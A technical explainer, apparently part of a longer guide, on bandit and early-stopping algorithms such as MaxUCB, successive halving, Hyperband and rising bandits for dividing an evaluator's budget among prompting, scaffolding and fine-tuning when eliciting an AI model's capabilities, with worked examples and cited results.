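MaxUCB replaces the average score in ordinary UCB with the highest score, and its bonus shrinks much faster. For a fixed *t*, pulling an arm four times as often halves the ordinary bonus but cuts MaxUCB's to a sixteenth.

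Suppose an evaluator has made 20 attempts, with scores from 0 to 1 and α set to 0.5. For the 21st attempt, the indices might be:

| Family | Attempts | Highest score | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 12 | 0.56 | 0.016 | 0.576 |
| Scaffolding | 5 | 0.50 | 0.093 | 0.593 |
| Fine-tuning | 3 | 0.40 | 0.257 | 0.657 |

Fine-tuning gets the next attempt despite having the lowest score. If that attempt brings no improvement, fine-tuning's index falls to 0.549 and scaffolding is next. If that brings no improvement either, the algorithm returns to prompting.

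The proof for MaxUCB assumes that an arm's scores are independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change. With a suitable α, the number of pulls wasted on each inferior arm then grows a little faster than the square root of *T*. The regret shrinks roughly in proportion to log *T* divided by that square root, and grows with the number of arms. The algorithm does best when the arms' highest scores are far apart and the best arm often scores near its maximum. Because this bound leaves out constant factors, it is little help in predicting the regret of a search of 30 attempts. The ideal α also depends on properties of the arms that are unknown in advance, so Rezaei Balef and colleagues recommend 0.5 based on their experiments.

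Rezaei Balef and colleagues compared several bandit algorithms with a single search over all models and settings. On the TabRepoRaw benchmark, MaxUCB beat the single search on 24 of 30 datasets, while ordinary UCB beat it on only 9. But QoMax-SDA and Max-Median, two other algorithms designed for the max k-armed problem, beat it on only 9 and 6, respectively. Having the right goal did not help these two much, which the researchers attribute to the algorithms' assumptions about the scores being too weak or not fitting them.

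The choice of algorithm mattered less on YaHPOGym, a benchmark with 103 datasets. MaxUCB beat the single search on 64 of them and ordinary UCB on 62. On some of these datasets, the best arm changed during the search. Rising Bandits, an algorithm for arms that improve with effort, performed better there on average than MaxUCB.

### PS-Max and PS-PFN

MaxUCB relies on every arm's scores having a similar shape, which is doubtful when the arms are as different as fine-tuning and prompting. Rezaei Balef and Eggensperger designed two algorithms that instead predict the best score each arm will reach.

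Both start from Thompson sampling, a 1933 method that keeps a probability distribution for each arm's reward, draws one random value from each, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. PS-Max instead draws from the distribution of the best score in *t* independent pulls. If *F* is the probability that one pull scores at most *x*, the probability that the best of *t* pulls does is *F<sup>t</sup>*. PS-Max therefore draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and takes the score at which *F* equals *u*<sup>1/*t*</sup>. With *u* = 0.5 and *t* = 20, this is about the 97th percentile of the arm's scores, whereas ordinary Thompson sampling would take the median.

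PS-Max still assumes that the arm's distribution stays the same. PS-PFN replaces the formula with a prior-data fitted network, a neural network that Rezaei Balef and Eggensperger trained on artificial sequences of scores, some almost level and others rising over time. Given an arm's best scores so far, the network predicts a distribution for the best score after a chosen number of pulls. It needs no retraining for a new problem, but it is slower than the simpler algorithms, and the accuracy of its predictions depends on how closely the artificial sequences resemble the real ones.

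Their most relevant test uses five kinds of workflow as arms. Two fine-tune pre-trained models for tabular data (XTab and TabForestPFN), and one tunes the settings of a neural network. Another runs FLAML, an automated system that chooses and tunes standard algorithms, and the last combines predictions from versions of a pre-trained model, TabPFN. Each search had two hours on each of 30 datasets. The table shows the number of datasets on which PS-PFN won, tied and lost.

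| Budget used | Against MaxUCB | Against Rising Bandits |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 18 wins, 4 ties, 8 losses | 24 wins, 3 ties, 3 losses |
| Two thirds | 18 wins, 3 ties, 9 losses | 27 wins, 0 ties, 3 losses |
| All | 16 wins, 4 ties, 10 losses | 24 wins, 0 ties, 6 losses |

PS-PFN's advantage over Rising Bandits is large throughout, but its advantage over MaxUCB is much less certain. The p-value for the comparison with MaxUCB was 0.049 at one third and two thirds of the budget, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and 0.18 at the full budget. By then PS-PFN still won more often than MaxUCB, but by smaller margins than it lost, so MaxUCB had the lower average loss (0.298 against 0.313). The simpler PS-Max had also caught up, with 14 wins to PS-PFN's 13.

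Results were also mixed on the other benchmarks, which involve only ordinary tuning. At the full budget, PS-PFN beat MaxUCB on 68 of 100 YaHPOGym datasets but lost to it on 19 of 30 in TabRepoRaw. An evaluator could reasonably start with MaxUCB, which takes only one line of arithmetic.

Accounting for the time each pull takes, as Rezaei Balef and Eggensperger's other versions do, can change which arm looks best. In one of their examples, a model called CatBoost did better than a neural network when each had 30 pulls, but the neural network did better when it was given the 50 pulls it could complete in the same time. On the five-workflow benchmark, the cost-aware PS-PFN fitted in 17% more pulls, but across the benchmarks the extra pulls didn't reliably improve the final results.

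### From tabular data to elicitation

The same goal applies to elicitation because it follows from what evaluators report, not from anything particular to tabular data. The algorithms are also easy to transfer in practice, since MaxUCB needs only a score for each attempt.

The tabular experiments can't show whether elicitation scores bunch near their maximum. Bunching is plausible for prompts on a multiple-choice test, where many sensible wordings do about equally well. It is much less plausible for a long task that the model either completes or fails. On AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones, a series of attempts with too few tokens would have produced only failures. Such scores are closer to Nishihara and colleagues' rare prizes. Partial credit for each stage completed might help, since an attempt that got further would score higher.

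Simulations suggest that the algorithms would struggle with rare successes. MaxUCB did worse on artificial arms that departed from its assumptions. Rezaei Balef and Eggensperger trained a version of PS-PFN for arms with mostly low scores and a few high ones, but it performed poorly even on those arms. They think such arms probably need more exploration than the budget allowed.

Elicitation differs from these experiments in two other ways. The standard tuning benchmarks allowed 200 or more steps, while an evaluator may manage only a few dozen attempts across all families. An automatic tuner ran the search within each arm, whereas in elicitation an engineer may read a failed transcript and have an idea that helps with a different family. Rezaei Balef and colleagues mention fine-tuning and prompt engineering only as directions for future work.

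An evaluator can at least check whether development scores cluster near the best one. If several different scaffolds score within a few points of the best, MaxUCB's assumption is reasonable for that family, at least for the kinds of scaffold tried so far. If one scaffold scores far above the rest, the family's maximum could be much higher still, and a rapidly shrinking bonus might lead the evaluator to abandon the family too soon. In that case, it is safer to divide effort more equally among the three families.

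## Successive halving and Hyperband worked through on an elicitation budget

An equal split protects families that start slowly, but it also keeps giving budget to configurations that are plainly poor. Successive halving compromises by starting with an equal split, dropping the worse half of the configurations, and dividing the next part of the budget equally among the rest. Hyperband repeats this with different numbers of configurations, for evaluators who don't know how early they can safely drop a configuration.

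### The steps of successive halving

Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced the algorithm for arms with noisy scores. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, applied it to machine-learning models whose scores change as training continues. With *K* configurations and a budget of *B* units, it works as follows:

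1. Divide the budget equally among log<sub>2</sub> *K* rounds, rounding the number of rounds up if necessary.
2. Divide the round's share equally among the configurations still in the search.
3. Score each of them on the development set and drop the worse half.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one configuration is left, and recommend it.

Every round has the same budget but half as many configurations, so the effort for each one doubles from round to round.

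The algorithm needs a unit of effort that means the same for every configuration. Money is the obvious choice, though the evaluator then has to put a price on staff hours. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, used dollars when they replayed recorded runs of coding agents. On SWE-bench, halving reached their selection target for 6.6% of the price of testing everything, given advance knowledge of what each task would cost.

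### Eight configurations and 96 units

Suppose an evaluator has eight configurations (three prompts, three scaffolds and two training recipes) and 96 units to spend. Each unit is $250 spent on rewording a prompt, improving a scaffold or continuing a training run. The evaluator has already paid for the training data.

Eight configurations need three rounds of 32 units. In the first round each configuration gets 4 units. The four survivors get 8 more each, and the two finalists then get another 16 each. These invented scores show the percentage of development tasks that the model completes:

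| Configuration | After 4 units | After 12 units | After 28 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 41 | 42 | |
| Prompt 2 | 46 | 48 | |
| Prompt 3 | 38 | | |
| Scaffold 1 | 35 | | |
| Scaffold 2 | 43 | 52 | 56 |
| Scaffold 3 | 29 | | |
| Recipe 1 | 31 | | |
| Recipe 2 | 40 | 51 | 61 |

Successive halving drops Prompt 3, Scaffold 1, Scaffold 3 and Recipe 1 after the first round. The two remaining prompts lead or nearly lead at that stage but hardly improve, and both are dropped after the second round. Recipe 2 wins the last round with a score of 61.

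An equal split would have given each configuration 12 units. At that point, Scaffold 2 was one point ahead of Recipe 2, so the evaluator would have recommended Scaffold 2 unless one of the four configurations eliminated early had reached 52. Halving found the better configuration because it used only 4 units on each of those four, which left 28 for each finalist.

The result was also partly luck. Recipe 2 survived the first round by scoring two points higher than Prompt 3. On a development set of 200 tasks, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a rerun could easily have reversed their order.

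Halving needs few tests, which helps when testing takes a lot of time or compute. The example takes 14 tests on the development set: eight, then four, then two. An algorithm such as UCB, which chooses again after every unit, would need a new score after each of the 96 units. In Jamieson and Talwalkar's experiment with ten settings of a regression model, two algorithms that scored the model after every step needed the fewest training steps, but halving and a similar elimination method finished in less time. In another of their experiments, with 100 settings of a classifier, halving reached the same low error more than ten times faster than an equal split.

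Splitting the budget equally among rounds is a convention. An evaluator could spend more in the early rounds, to avoid dropping good configurations by mistake, or more in the late rounds, to separate close finalists. *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* (2026), which studies a related family of elimination methods, lists this trade-off as an open problem.

### The guarantee for noisy scores

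Karnin and colleagues' guarantee covers finished configurations, whose true averages stay fixed while testing makes the estimates more precise. A pull is then one more test task, as in a search over a pool of prompts. Lalitha, Kalantari and colleagues (2023), in *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances*, state the bound as

$$P(\text{wrong arm}) \le 3\log_2 K \, \exp\!\left(-\frac{T}{8\,H_2\log_2 K}\right), \qquad H_2=\max_{i\ge 2}\frac{i}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

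Here *K* is the number of arms and *T* is the total number of pulls. The arms are numbered from the highest true average to the lowest, and Δ<sub>i</sub> is the gap between the true averages of the best arm and arm *i*, on a scale from 0 to 1. *H*<sub>2</sub> measures how hard the problem is, and it is large when one arm is very close to the best or many are fairly close. The chance of error falls exponentially as *T* grows, and halving all the gaps quadruples the number of pulls needed for the same guarantee.

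An evaluator might have eight prompts, one that succeeds on 60% of tasks and seven that succeed on 50%. The gap between the best prompt and each of the others is 0.1, so *H*<sub>2</sub> is 8/0.01, or 800. The evaluator would need about 100,000 test runs to bring the bound down to 5%.

In practice, far fewer runs than the bound requires would be enough. With 2,400 runs, halving tests each remaining prompt on 100 tasks in the first round, 200 in the second and 400 in the third, and its chance of missing the best prompt is about 4% under a normal approximation. The bound shows how the necessary budget grows with the number of prompts and the closeness of their scores, but an evaluator shouldn't use it to set a budget.

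An equal split of the same 2,400 runs would pick the wrong prompt about as often as halving, because the other seven prompts are all equally hard to rule out. Halving does better when some prompts are obviously bad, because their share of the runs can go to the others.

The bound also punishes near ties that hardly matter. If the second-best prompt succeeded on 59% of tasks instead of 50%, *H*<sub>2</sub> would jump from 800 to 20,000, although choosing that prompt by mistake would lose only one percentage point. Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, therefore bound the chance that halving returns an arm more than ε worse than the best:

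$$P(\text{loss} > \varepsilon) \le 3\log_2 K \, \exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2\,T}{32\,K\log_2 K}\right).$$

The gap between the top two arms no longer appears. The evaluator can choose ε afterwards, since the algorithm never uses it.

Both bounds assume that an arm's results are independent draws from a fixed distribution. They apply to testing finished prompts on randomly chosen tasks, but not to the 96-unit example, where the work itself raises the scores.

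Halving is also close to optimal only when all arms are about equally noisy. Lalitha and colleagues remove that restriction by dividing each round's pulls among the arms in proportion to the variance of their results. On pass/fail tasks, a prompt that succeeds half the time has a variance of 0.25 and one that succeeds 5% of the time has a variance of about 0.05, so the first should get about five times as many test tasks. When the variances are unknown, their algorithm estimates them during the search, and it outperformed ordinary halving in most of their experiments.

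### The guarantee for scores that settle

Jamieson and Talwalkar's guarantee is closer to the 96-unit example. They assume that each configuration's score converges to a limit as work on it continues, though the score may rise, fall or fluctuate on the way.

Let ν<sub>i</sub> be the limit of configuration *i*'s score, with configurations again numbered from best to worst. Let γ(*t*) be the most that any configuration's score can differ from its limit after *t* units of work. If two configurations have limits of 60 and 50, a comparison between them is safe once both scores are less than 5 points from their limits. Before that, the worse one could be ahead.

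Write γ<sup>−1</sup>(*x*) for the number of units after which every score is within *x* of its limit. Turned round for scores, where Jamieson and Talwalkar use errors, the theorem says that halving returns the best configuration if

$$B > 2\lceil\log_2 K\rceil\,\max_{i\ge2}\; i\left(1+\gamma^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\nu_1-\nu_i}{2}\right)\right).$$

The half-brackets mean rounding up. Unlike the bounds for noisy scores, this one gives certainty once the budget is large enough. The required budget is small if scores settle quickly or the configurations' final scores are far apart.

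The guarantee favours halving over an equal split only when there are many configurations. In one of Jamieson and Talwalkar's examples, the limits are evenly spaced and each configuration's distance from its limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t*. The budget that guarantees halving will succeed then grows like 4*K* log<sub>2</sub> *K*, while an equal split needs something like *K*<sup>2</sup> in the worst case. Halving's budget is three eighths of the equal split's with 64 configurations, the same with 16, and one and a half times as large with eight. The theorem therefore gives an evaluator with eight configurations no reason to prefer halving, though an equal split isn't necessarily better, because halving may well succeed on less than its guaranteed budget.

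Nobody can check the condition in advance, because it depends on how fast scores settle. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that nobody can check it afterwards either. The search dropped Recipe 1 at a score of 31, and further training might have taken it past 61. Scores from a search that stopped early can't rule that out, which is why dropping fine-tuning too soon is a serious risk.

For budgets too small to satisfy the condition, there is a weaker guarantee. The final score of the configuration that halving recommends falls short of the best by at most

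$$2\lceil\log_2 K\rceil\;\gamma\!\left(\left\lfloor\frac{B}{K\lceil\log_2 K\rceil}\right\rfloor\right),$$

where the lower half-brackets mean rounding down. For an equal split, the corresponding limit is 2γ(*B*/*K*). Jamieson and Talwalkar describe this as a fall-back, which ensures that halving can't do much worse than an equal split.

The fall-back guarantee is of little use in a small search. With eight configurations and 96 units, the shortfall is at most 6γ(4) for halving and 2γ(12) for an equal split. If 61 is Recipe 2's limit, its score was 21 points short after 4 units and 10 points short after 12. Halving's bound is therefore at least 126 points, which is useless on a 100-point scale, while the equal split's could be as low as 20.

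Like other standard bandit guarantees, the theorem also assumes that work on one configuration doesn't change the scores of the others. This assumption often fails in elicitation.

### Many configurations briefly, or few thoroughly?

In successive halving, the evaluator must choose how many configurations to start with. The 96 units could go to 32 configurations, an average of 3 units each, or to 4, an average of 24 each.

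Starting with many configurations is better when good ones are rare and early scores reveal them, while starting with few is better when scores settle slowly, or when most configurations end up about equally good and only long trials can separate them. The evaluator usually doesn't know before the search which case applies.

Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018), in *Hyperband*, respond by trying several starting numbers. The evaluator chooses *R*, the most units that any one configuration can get, and a reduction factor η. Each round keeps the best 1/η of the configurations and gives each survivor η times as much effort as before. A full run of halving from one starting number is called a *bracket*. With *s*<sub>max</sub> as log<sub>η</sub> *R* rounded down, the brackets run from *s* = *s*<sub>max</sub> to *s* = 0, and each starts with

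$$n_s=\left\lceil\frac{s_{\max}+1}{s+1}\,\eta^{s}\right\rceil \text{ configurations at } r_s=R\,\eta^{-s}\text{ units each.}$$

With *R* = 27 and η = 3, *s*<sub>max</sub> is 3 and there are four brackets:

| Bracket | First round | Second round | Third round | Fourth round | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 3 | 27 at 1 unit | 9 at 3 | 3 at 9 | 1 at 27 | 108 |
| *s* = 2 | 12 at 3 units | 4 at 9 | 1 at 27 | | 99 |
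| *s* = 1 | 6 at 9 units | 2 at 27 | | | 108 |
| *s* = 0 | 4 at 27 units | | | | 108 |

The search uses 423 units in all and starts 49 configurations, of which eight get the full 27 units. At the end, the evaluator recommends the one with the best score. (Software may round the starting numbers differently. Li and colleagues' own table for *R* = 81 starts its second bracket with 27 configurations, where the formula gives 34.)

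The total assumes that each configuration starts from scratch in every round. If work can resume where it stopped, a survivor that moves from 3 units to 9 needs only 6 more, and the total falls to 357. Engineers routinely resume work on a scaffold, and a training run can resume from a saved copy of the model.

One unit has to be enough to produce a meaningful score. A training recipe that shows no improvement before 9 units has no fair chance in the first two brackets. Finding 49 different configurations may also be hard. A language model can write dozens of prompts in minutes, but few teams have dozens of distinct scaffold designs.

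Machine-written prompts can create the opposite problem, because there may be more of them than the evaluator can test even once. Zhao and colleagues run halving on random subsets of increasing size and recommend the best arm found in any of them. They tested this on 5,969 captions from a *New Yorker* cartoon contest, where each pull was one reader's rating. After 4,000 ratings, their method's simple regret was about 0.11, compared with 0.18 for the leading earlier method. *Box Thirding* (2026) also addresses budgets too small to sample every arm properly.

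### What the last bracket protects against, and its price

The last bracket takes four configurations at random and gives each the full 27 units, which is ordinary random search. If early scores are misleading, the first bracket may discard every good configuration it contains, but the last bracket will still give a fair test to any it draws.

This protection uses 108 of the 423 units, about a quarter. The whole search uses about four times as many units as a single bracket, or *s*<sub>max</sub> + 1 times as many in general. Li and colleagues prove that Hyperband needs a budget larger by at most logarithmic factors than halving with the best starting number, but a factor of four matters to an evaluator with a small budget.

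Suppose that 5% of configurations are excellent and that an evaluator can recognise one after spending 27 units on it. The table compares three ways of spending roughly the same budget. For each, it gives the chance that at least one excellent configuration gets a full test, first if early scores always pick out the excellent ones and then if early scores are pure noise.

| Plan | Units | Configurations started | Early scores reliable | Early scores pure noise |
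|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bracket only, run four times | 432 | 108 | over 99% | 19% |
| Hyperband, run once | 423 | 49 | 92% | 34% |
| Full tests only | 405 | 15 | 54% | 54% |

Hyperband is neither the best nor the worst plan in either case. It is a hedge, and an evaluator who has good evidence about early scores from earlier evaluations shouldn't spend budget on that hedge. Li and colleagues agree that such an evaluator should put most of the budget into the bracket most likely to work.

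On three image-recognition datasets, Li and colleagues found that Hyperband reached good settings for a neural network more than 20 times faster than random search, but repeating the first bracket alone did even better on two of them. The first bracket beat the full Hyperband, which hedges across all the brackets, in all but two of their experiments, and they write that with hindsight they should have run only that one. In one of the exceptions, tuning a small network to read handwritten digits, the second of five brackets was the best and Hyperband did nearly as well.

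The other exception was a comparison on 117 datasets, with an hour for each search, in which random search with twice the time beat Hyperband and every other method. On the large datasets, only a handful of configurations fitted into the hour. Many of the others were so small that starting a configuration took longer than training it, so stopping early saved little. An evaluator who needs two days to build a scaffold and two hours to test it would also save little by stopping the test early.

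The possible gain is also smaller in a small search. When effort and time are proportional, Hyperband can be at most *R*/(*s*<sub>max</sub> + 1) times as fast as random search. That limit was about 50 in Li and colleagues' experiments, but it is less than 7 for *R* = 27 and η = 3.

Hyperband's guarantee requires the assumptions of successive halving and also that configurations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Random hyperparameters meet this requirement, but prompts don't if an engineer reads the failures of the first ten before writing the next ten. An evaluator wouldn't want to forbid this just to keep the guarantee, but it does affect the comparison between brackets. Later brackets may win because they got better ideas rather than because longer trials worked better.

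### Drawing from every family

Li and colleagues' experiments drew configurations at random from a single space of settings. With three families, random draws can leave one out. If each draw is equally likely to be a prompt, a scaffold or a training recipe, the chance that the four full-effort configurations in the last bracket include no fine-tuning is

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^4=\tfrac{16}{81}\approx 20\%.$$

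The same is true of the other two families, and the chance that at least one of the three is missing is about 56%. The last bracket is meant to protect slow starters from early elimination, so it's a bad place to omit fine-tuning, which may well be the slowest to start.

The gap is larger if the evaluator draws from a list of everything the team has thought of. Prompts are quick to write, so the list might contain 40 prompts, eight scaffolds and two training recipes. Four random draws would include neither training recipe about 85% of the time.

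Running Hyperband a second time would lower the 20% to about 4% but take another 423 units. Drawing a fixed number of configurations from each family removes the gap and needs almost no extra budget. The first three brackets start with 27, 12 and 6 configurations, which divide into nine, four and two from each family. The last bracket starts with four, which doesn't divide evenly by three, so the evaluator can either run three, one from each family, and use 27 fewer units, or run six and use 54 more.

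Six may be worth the extra effort. If one training recipe in five works well, a single draw misses the good ones 80% of the time, and two draws miss them 64% of the time.

In the other brackets, drawing a fixed number of configurations from each family ensures that the family enters but not that it survives. In the first bracket, the nine survivors of the opening round could all be prompts. The evaluator can prevent this by comparing configurations only within their own family until the last cut. The best three of nine in each family then move up to 3 units, the best one in each moves up to 9 units, and the three family winners compete for the single place at 27. The numbers in each round stay the same, so the bracket still uses 108 units. However, a weak family keeps places that stronger configurations from other families would otherwise have taken. If scaffolds are hopeless for the task,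 a third of the effort in the first three rounds is wasted.

Comparisons within families matter even more when several configurations run at the same time. Ordinary halving promotes configurations only after the whole round has finished, so one slow training run can hold up every prompt. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) describes how this leaves computers idle. ASHA, the asynchronous version from Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018) in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning*, promotes a configuration as soon as it ranks in the top 1/η of those that have finished at its level so far. When none qualifies, it starts a new configuration at the bottom level.

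ASHA therefore spends some effort on configurations that it promotes early but that would not have made the cut at the end of the round. Their number is roughly the square root of the number tried. That is about 30 when 900 are tried, but about 5 when 27 are tried and only nine should move up at all. If families are ranked together, the errors would also favor the faster ones. Prompts finish within hours and training runs within days, so for the first few days the algorithm would compare prompts only with other prompts, and all the early promotions would go to them. An evaluator who uses ASHA should therefore give each family its own ranking and its own share of the budget.

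## Techniques that pay off late

Separate rankings for each family of techniques keep quick prompts from crowding out slow training runs, but the evaluator eventually has to compare the families, and an early comparison can rank them wrongly. A prompt shows most of its value in its first test, whereas fine-tuning may show none until the evaluator has collected data, fixed the training code and completed a working run.

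### A recipe that starts flat

Two changes to the eight-configuration example would make successive halving fail. First, Recipe 2 scores 10% until it has had 10 units of work, and 65% from then on. The evaluator already has the training data, so they spend the early units getting the run to work. Second, Scaffold 2 scores 50% after 4 units and 58% after 28. The other six configurations score as before.

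When the first round ends, every configuration has had 4 units and Recipe 2 is in last place. Halving drops it, and the search ends with a reported score of 58%. An equal split gives each configuration 12 units, which takes Recipe 2 past its threshold, and the reported score is 65%.

Halving would have dropped the recipe even with a larger development set, because the 10% score was accurate. Halving dropped the recipe at 4 units, but the two score curves don't cross until 10. The equal split was lucky, since it would also have missed the recipe if the recipe had needed 13 units instead of 10.

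### Rising bandits and the extrapolation bound

In a rising bandit, an arm's score improves as somebody works on it. *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Metelli, Trovò and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to a 2016 paper by Heidari and colleagues, who used the word "improving". The 2022 paper also distinguishes *rested* arms, which change only when the player pulls them, from *restless* arms, which change as time passes. A scaffold is mostly rested, although one that relies on outside software may improve without the team working on it. The algorithms below assume rested arms.

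With such arms, the best plan in hindsight puts every unit into a single arm. Each unit spent on the others leaves the winner a little less developed, so the evaluator wants to rule out losing arms as early as possible. Li and colleagues, whose two-level search treats the tuning of each machine-learning algorithm as an arm, do this by assuming diminishing returns: each unit of effort adds no more than the unit before it. (Mathematicians call such a curve concave.) If *r*(*n*) is an arm's score after *n* units, its score after *m* more units can be at most

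$$r(n+m) \;\le\; r(n) + m\,\bigl(r(n)-r(n-1)\bigr).$$

Suppose a scaffold scores 40%, its last unit of work added 2 points, and 10 units of budget remain. If no later unit adds more than the last one did, spending all 10 on the scaffold will bring it to at most 60%, so the evaluator can safely drop it if a rival already scores 62%. If the last unit had added 5 points, the bound would be 90% and the scaffold would stay in the search. Halving would treat the two cases alike because it uses only the current score.

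Li and colleagues' algorithm gives every remaining arm one unit, recalculates the bounds, and drops any arm whose bound is no higher than another arm's current score. Once a single arm is left, it gets the rest of the budget.

The guarantee depends on γ, the number of units each arm needs before the bounds separate the best arm from all the others. With *K* arms, a budget of *T* units and *r*\* as the best arm's score, the final result falls short of the ideal by at most

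$$r^*(T) - r^*\bigl(T-(K-1)\gamma\bigr).$$

With three families, 30 units and a γ of 4, at most 8 units go to the losing families, and the best one gets at least 22. Li and colleagues also prove that the algorithm does no worse than an equal split under a condition that simplifies to γ ≤ *T*/*K*, which means the bounds must separate the arms before an equal split would run out of budget.

In one experiment with 16 machine-learning algorithms and 500 tuning trials, the method dropped 13 algorithms within the first 20% of the trials. It used another 30% to rule out two more, which left about half the trials for the best one. On ten datasets, it needed on average 12.6 times fewer trials than a joint search to reach the same validation accuracy. The gain was less consistent on fresh data. The method had the best validation accuracy on 26 of 30 datasets but the best test accuracy on only 20, and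 an evaluator would report the test score.

### How a flat start breaks the bound

After 4 units, Recipe 2 scores 10% and its last gain is zero, so the formula caps its future score at 10%, however much budget remains. Any rival above 10% eliminates it, which can happen after only two units, sooner than halving would drop it. The evaluator would also have what looks like a proof that the recipe was hopeless.

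Because real curves only roughly follow diminishing returns, Li and colleagues replace the last gain with the average of the last few, usually seven. This doesn't help Recipe 2, whose average gain after 8 units is still zero. Their proof for the averaged version compares the real curve with one that lies above it, has diminishing returns and levels off at the same score. The proof requires the gap between the two curves to shrink quickly enough. The gap can't shrink while the real score is flat, so a long flat start always violates this condition.

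Averaging matters for ordinary arms too. If the evaluator records the best score so far, the record of a single search rises in steps, with no gain on most attempts. If the record is 40, 55 and 55, the last gain is zero, so the unaveraged bound implies that no prompt can score above 55. The smooth curves that Li and colleagues show as evidence of diminishing returns are averages over 50 repetitions, but an evaluator normally has only one.

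Every algorithm needs some such assumption. *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum and Ravichandran, 2024) describes a case where one arm scores 0 until it has used half the budget and 1 afterwards, while all the others always score 0. The player has enough budget to take only one arm past the halfway point, and can only guess which.

Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues (2024), in *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits*, prove a similar result for two arms with very noisy scores. One arm always averages 0.75, and the other averages 0.5 until the last unit of the budget, when it either stays at 0.5 or jumps to 1. Every algorithm has at least a 22% chance of naming the wrong arm in at least one of these two cases, however large the budget.

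Some learning algorithms break the assumption of steady improvement with diminishing returns more often than others. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured how the error of more than 20 machine-learning algorithms changes with the amount of training data, on 72 datasets. About 14% of the curves departed significantly from the assumed pattern, and about 10% violated diminishing returns in particular. The share with either problem was 1.5% for decision trees but 28% for a simple neural network, which sometimes improved suddenly. Rescaling the input data removed most of the network's irregularities.

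Yan and colleagues also ran successive halving on two groups of five algorithms. It almost always chose the best algorithm or the runner-up in the group whose learning curves rarely crossed, but did so less often in the group whose curves often crossed. These are small models trained on tables of data, so the percentages don't carry over to fine-tuning a language model. Still, they make diminishing returns hard to defend as a safe default assumption, particularly for neural networks.

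### Rising bandits with noisy scores

The extrapolation bound also requires nearly exact scores. If each score has a standard error of 3.5 points, as with 200 development tasks, the difference between two independent tests has a standard error of about 5 points. Extrapolating that difference over 10 remaining units increases the error to about 50 points, so a scaffold that has stopped improving at 40% could appear to have a bound of 90%.

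Mussi and colleagues designed two algorithms for this situation. R-UCBE estimates an arm's recent slope by comparing its latest batch of scores with the batch before. It extends that slope to the end of the budget, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and pulls the arm with the highest total. R-SR works in phases without extrapolating, and ends each phase by dropping the arm with the lowest average over its most recent scores.

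For R-SR, they prove that

$$P(\text{wrong arm}) \le \binom{K}{2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon\,(T-K)}{8\,L_K\,H_2\,\sigma^2}\right).$$

The first factor on the right is the number of pairs of arms, ε is the share of each arm's scores that counts as recent, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The function *L<sub>K</sub>* grows slowly with the number of arms and is about 2.2 for eight arms. *H*<sub>2</sub> measures difficulty as it does in the guarantee for successive halving, but uses the gaps the arms would have after *T* units each.

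The bound holds only if the best arm has nearly levelled off before each cut. With eight arms, 96 units and an ε of 0.25, the first cut comes after 5 units per arm. If the best arm would end 40 points above the worst, its gains must have fallen to about 0.2 points per unit by the fourth unit. This excludes almost any technique whose gains come late, including one that improves steadily. In the running example, R-SR would drop Recipe 2 first.

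R-UCBE's guarantee has a different weakness in small searches. The algorithm's uncertainty bonus grows with the remaining budget, because a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the forecast. For an arm that has received 12 of the 96 units, with a noise level of 3.5 points, a bonus large enough to make the guarantee meaningful would be about 500 points on a 100-point scale. Bonuses that large would make the algorithm give every arm about the same effort.

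Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Mussi and colleagues prove that even with noiseless scores, every algorithm needs a minimum budget, because an arm that is about to level off can look exactly like one that will keep rising. If an arm's gains fade in proportion to *n*<sup>−β</sup>, the minimum grows with the gaps Δ<sub>i</sub> between the best arm and the others as

$$\sum_{i}\left(\frac{1}{8\Delta_i}\right)^{1/(\beta-1)}.$$

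Halving all the gaps doubles this minimum when β is 2 and quadruples it when β is 1.5, so slowly fading gains make the problem much harder. The proof requires at least nine arms when β is 2 and at least 65 when β is 1.5, so it covers a search over many configurations but not a choice among three families.

In simulations with five arms and very little noise, the best arm stopped changing once the budget passed 185 pulls. R-UCBE began to identify it reliably soon after that point, while R-SR needed about 1,000 pulls. But R-UCBE had used so many pulls on the other arms that the one it identified was still underdeveloped, and R-SR ended with the better score. R-SR's result is more useful to an evaluator, who has to report a score that was actually reached.

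R-UCBE was also much more sensitive to noise than R-SR. With a noise level of 0.5, typical of a single pass/fail task, it chose the wrong arm about 80% of the time at every budget, no better than guessing among the five arms.

In a real task of choosing among models trained on 50,000 film reviews, one model was best for budgets of up to 1,000 pulls and another from 2,000 onwards. R-UCBE picked the best model at 9 of the 11 budgets tested. R-SR did so at only 5, because it didn't pick the new leader until the budget reached 15,000. An equal split that averaged all of each model's scores never picked it. Each budget was run only once, so the exact counts are weak evidence, but the results show how slowly a method that compares only current scores can detect that one model has overtaken another.

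### Newer algorithms

*Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum, Garicano and colleagues, 2025) combines the extrapolation bound with a fallback. The algorithm uses up to half the budget trying to prove that one arm is best. If it can't, it tries arms in random order and abandons each one when its score falls below a rising threshold. In the worst case, the expected final score is at least a fraction of the best arm's, roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of arms. Such guarantees can be very weak in practice. With eight arms, the corresponding theorem for total score guarantees only about 1% of the best arm's total.

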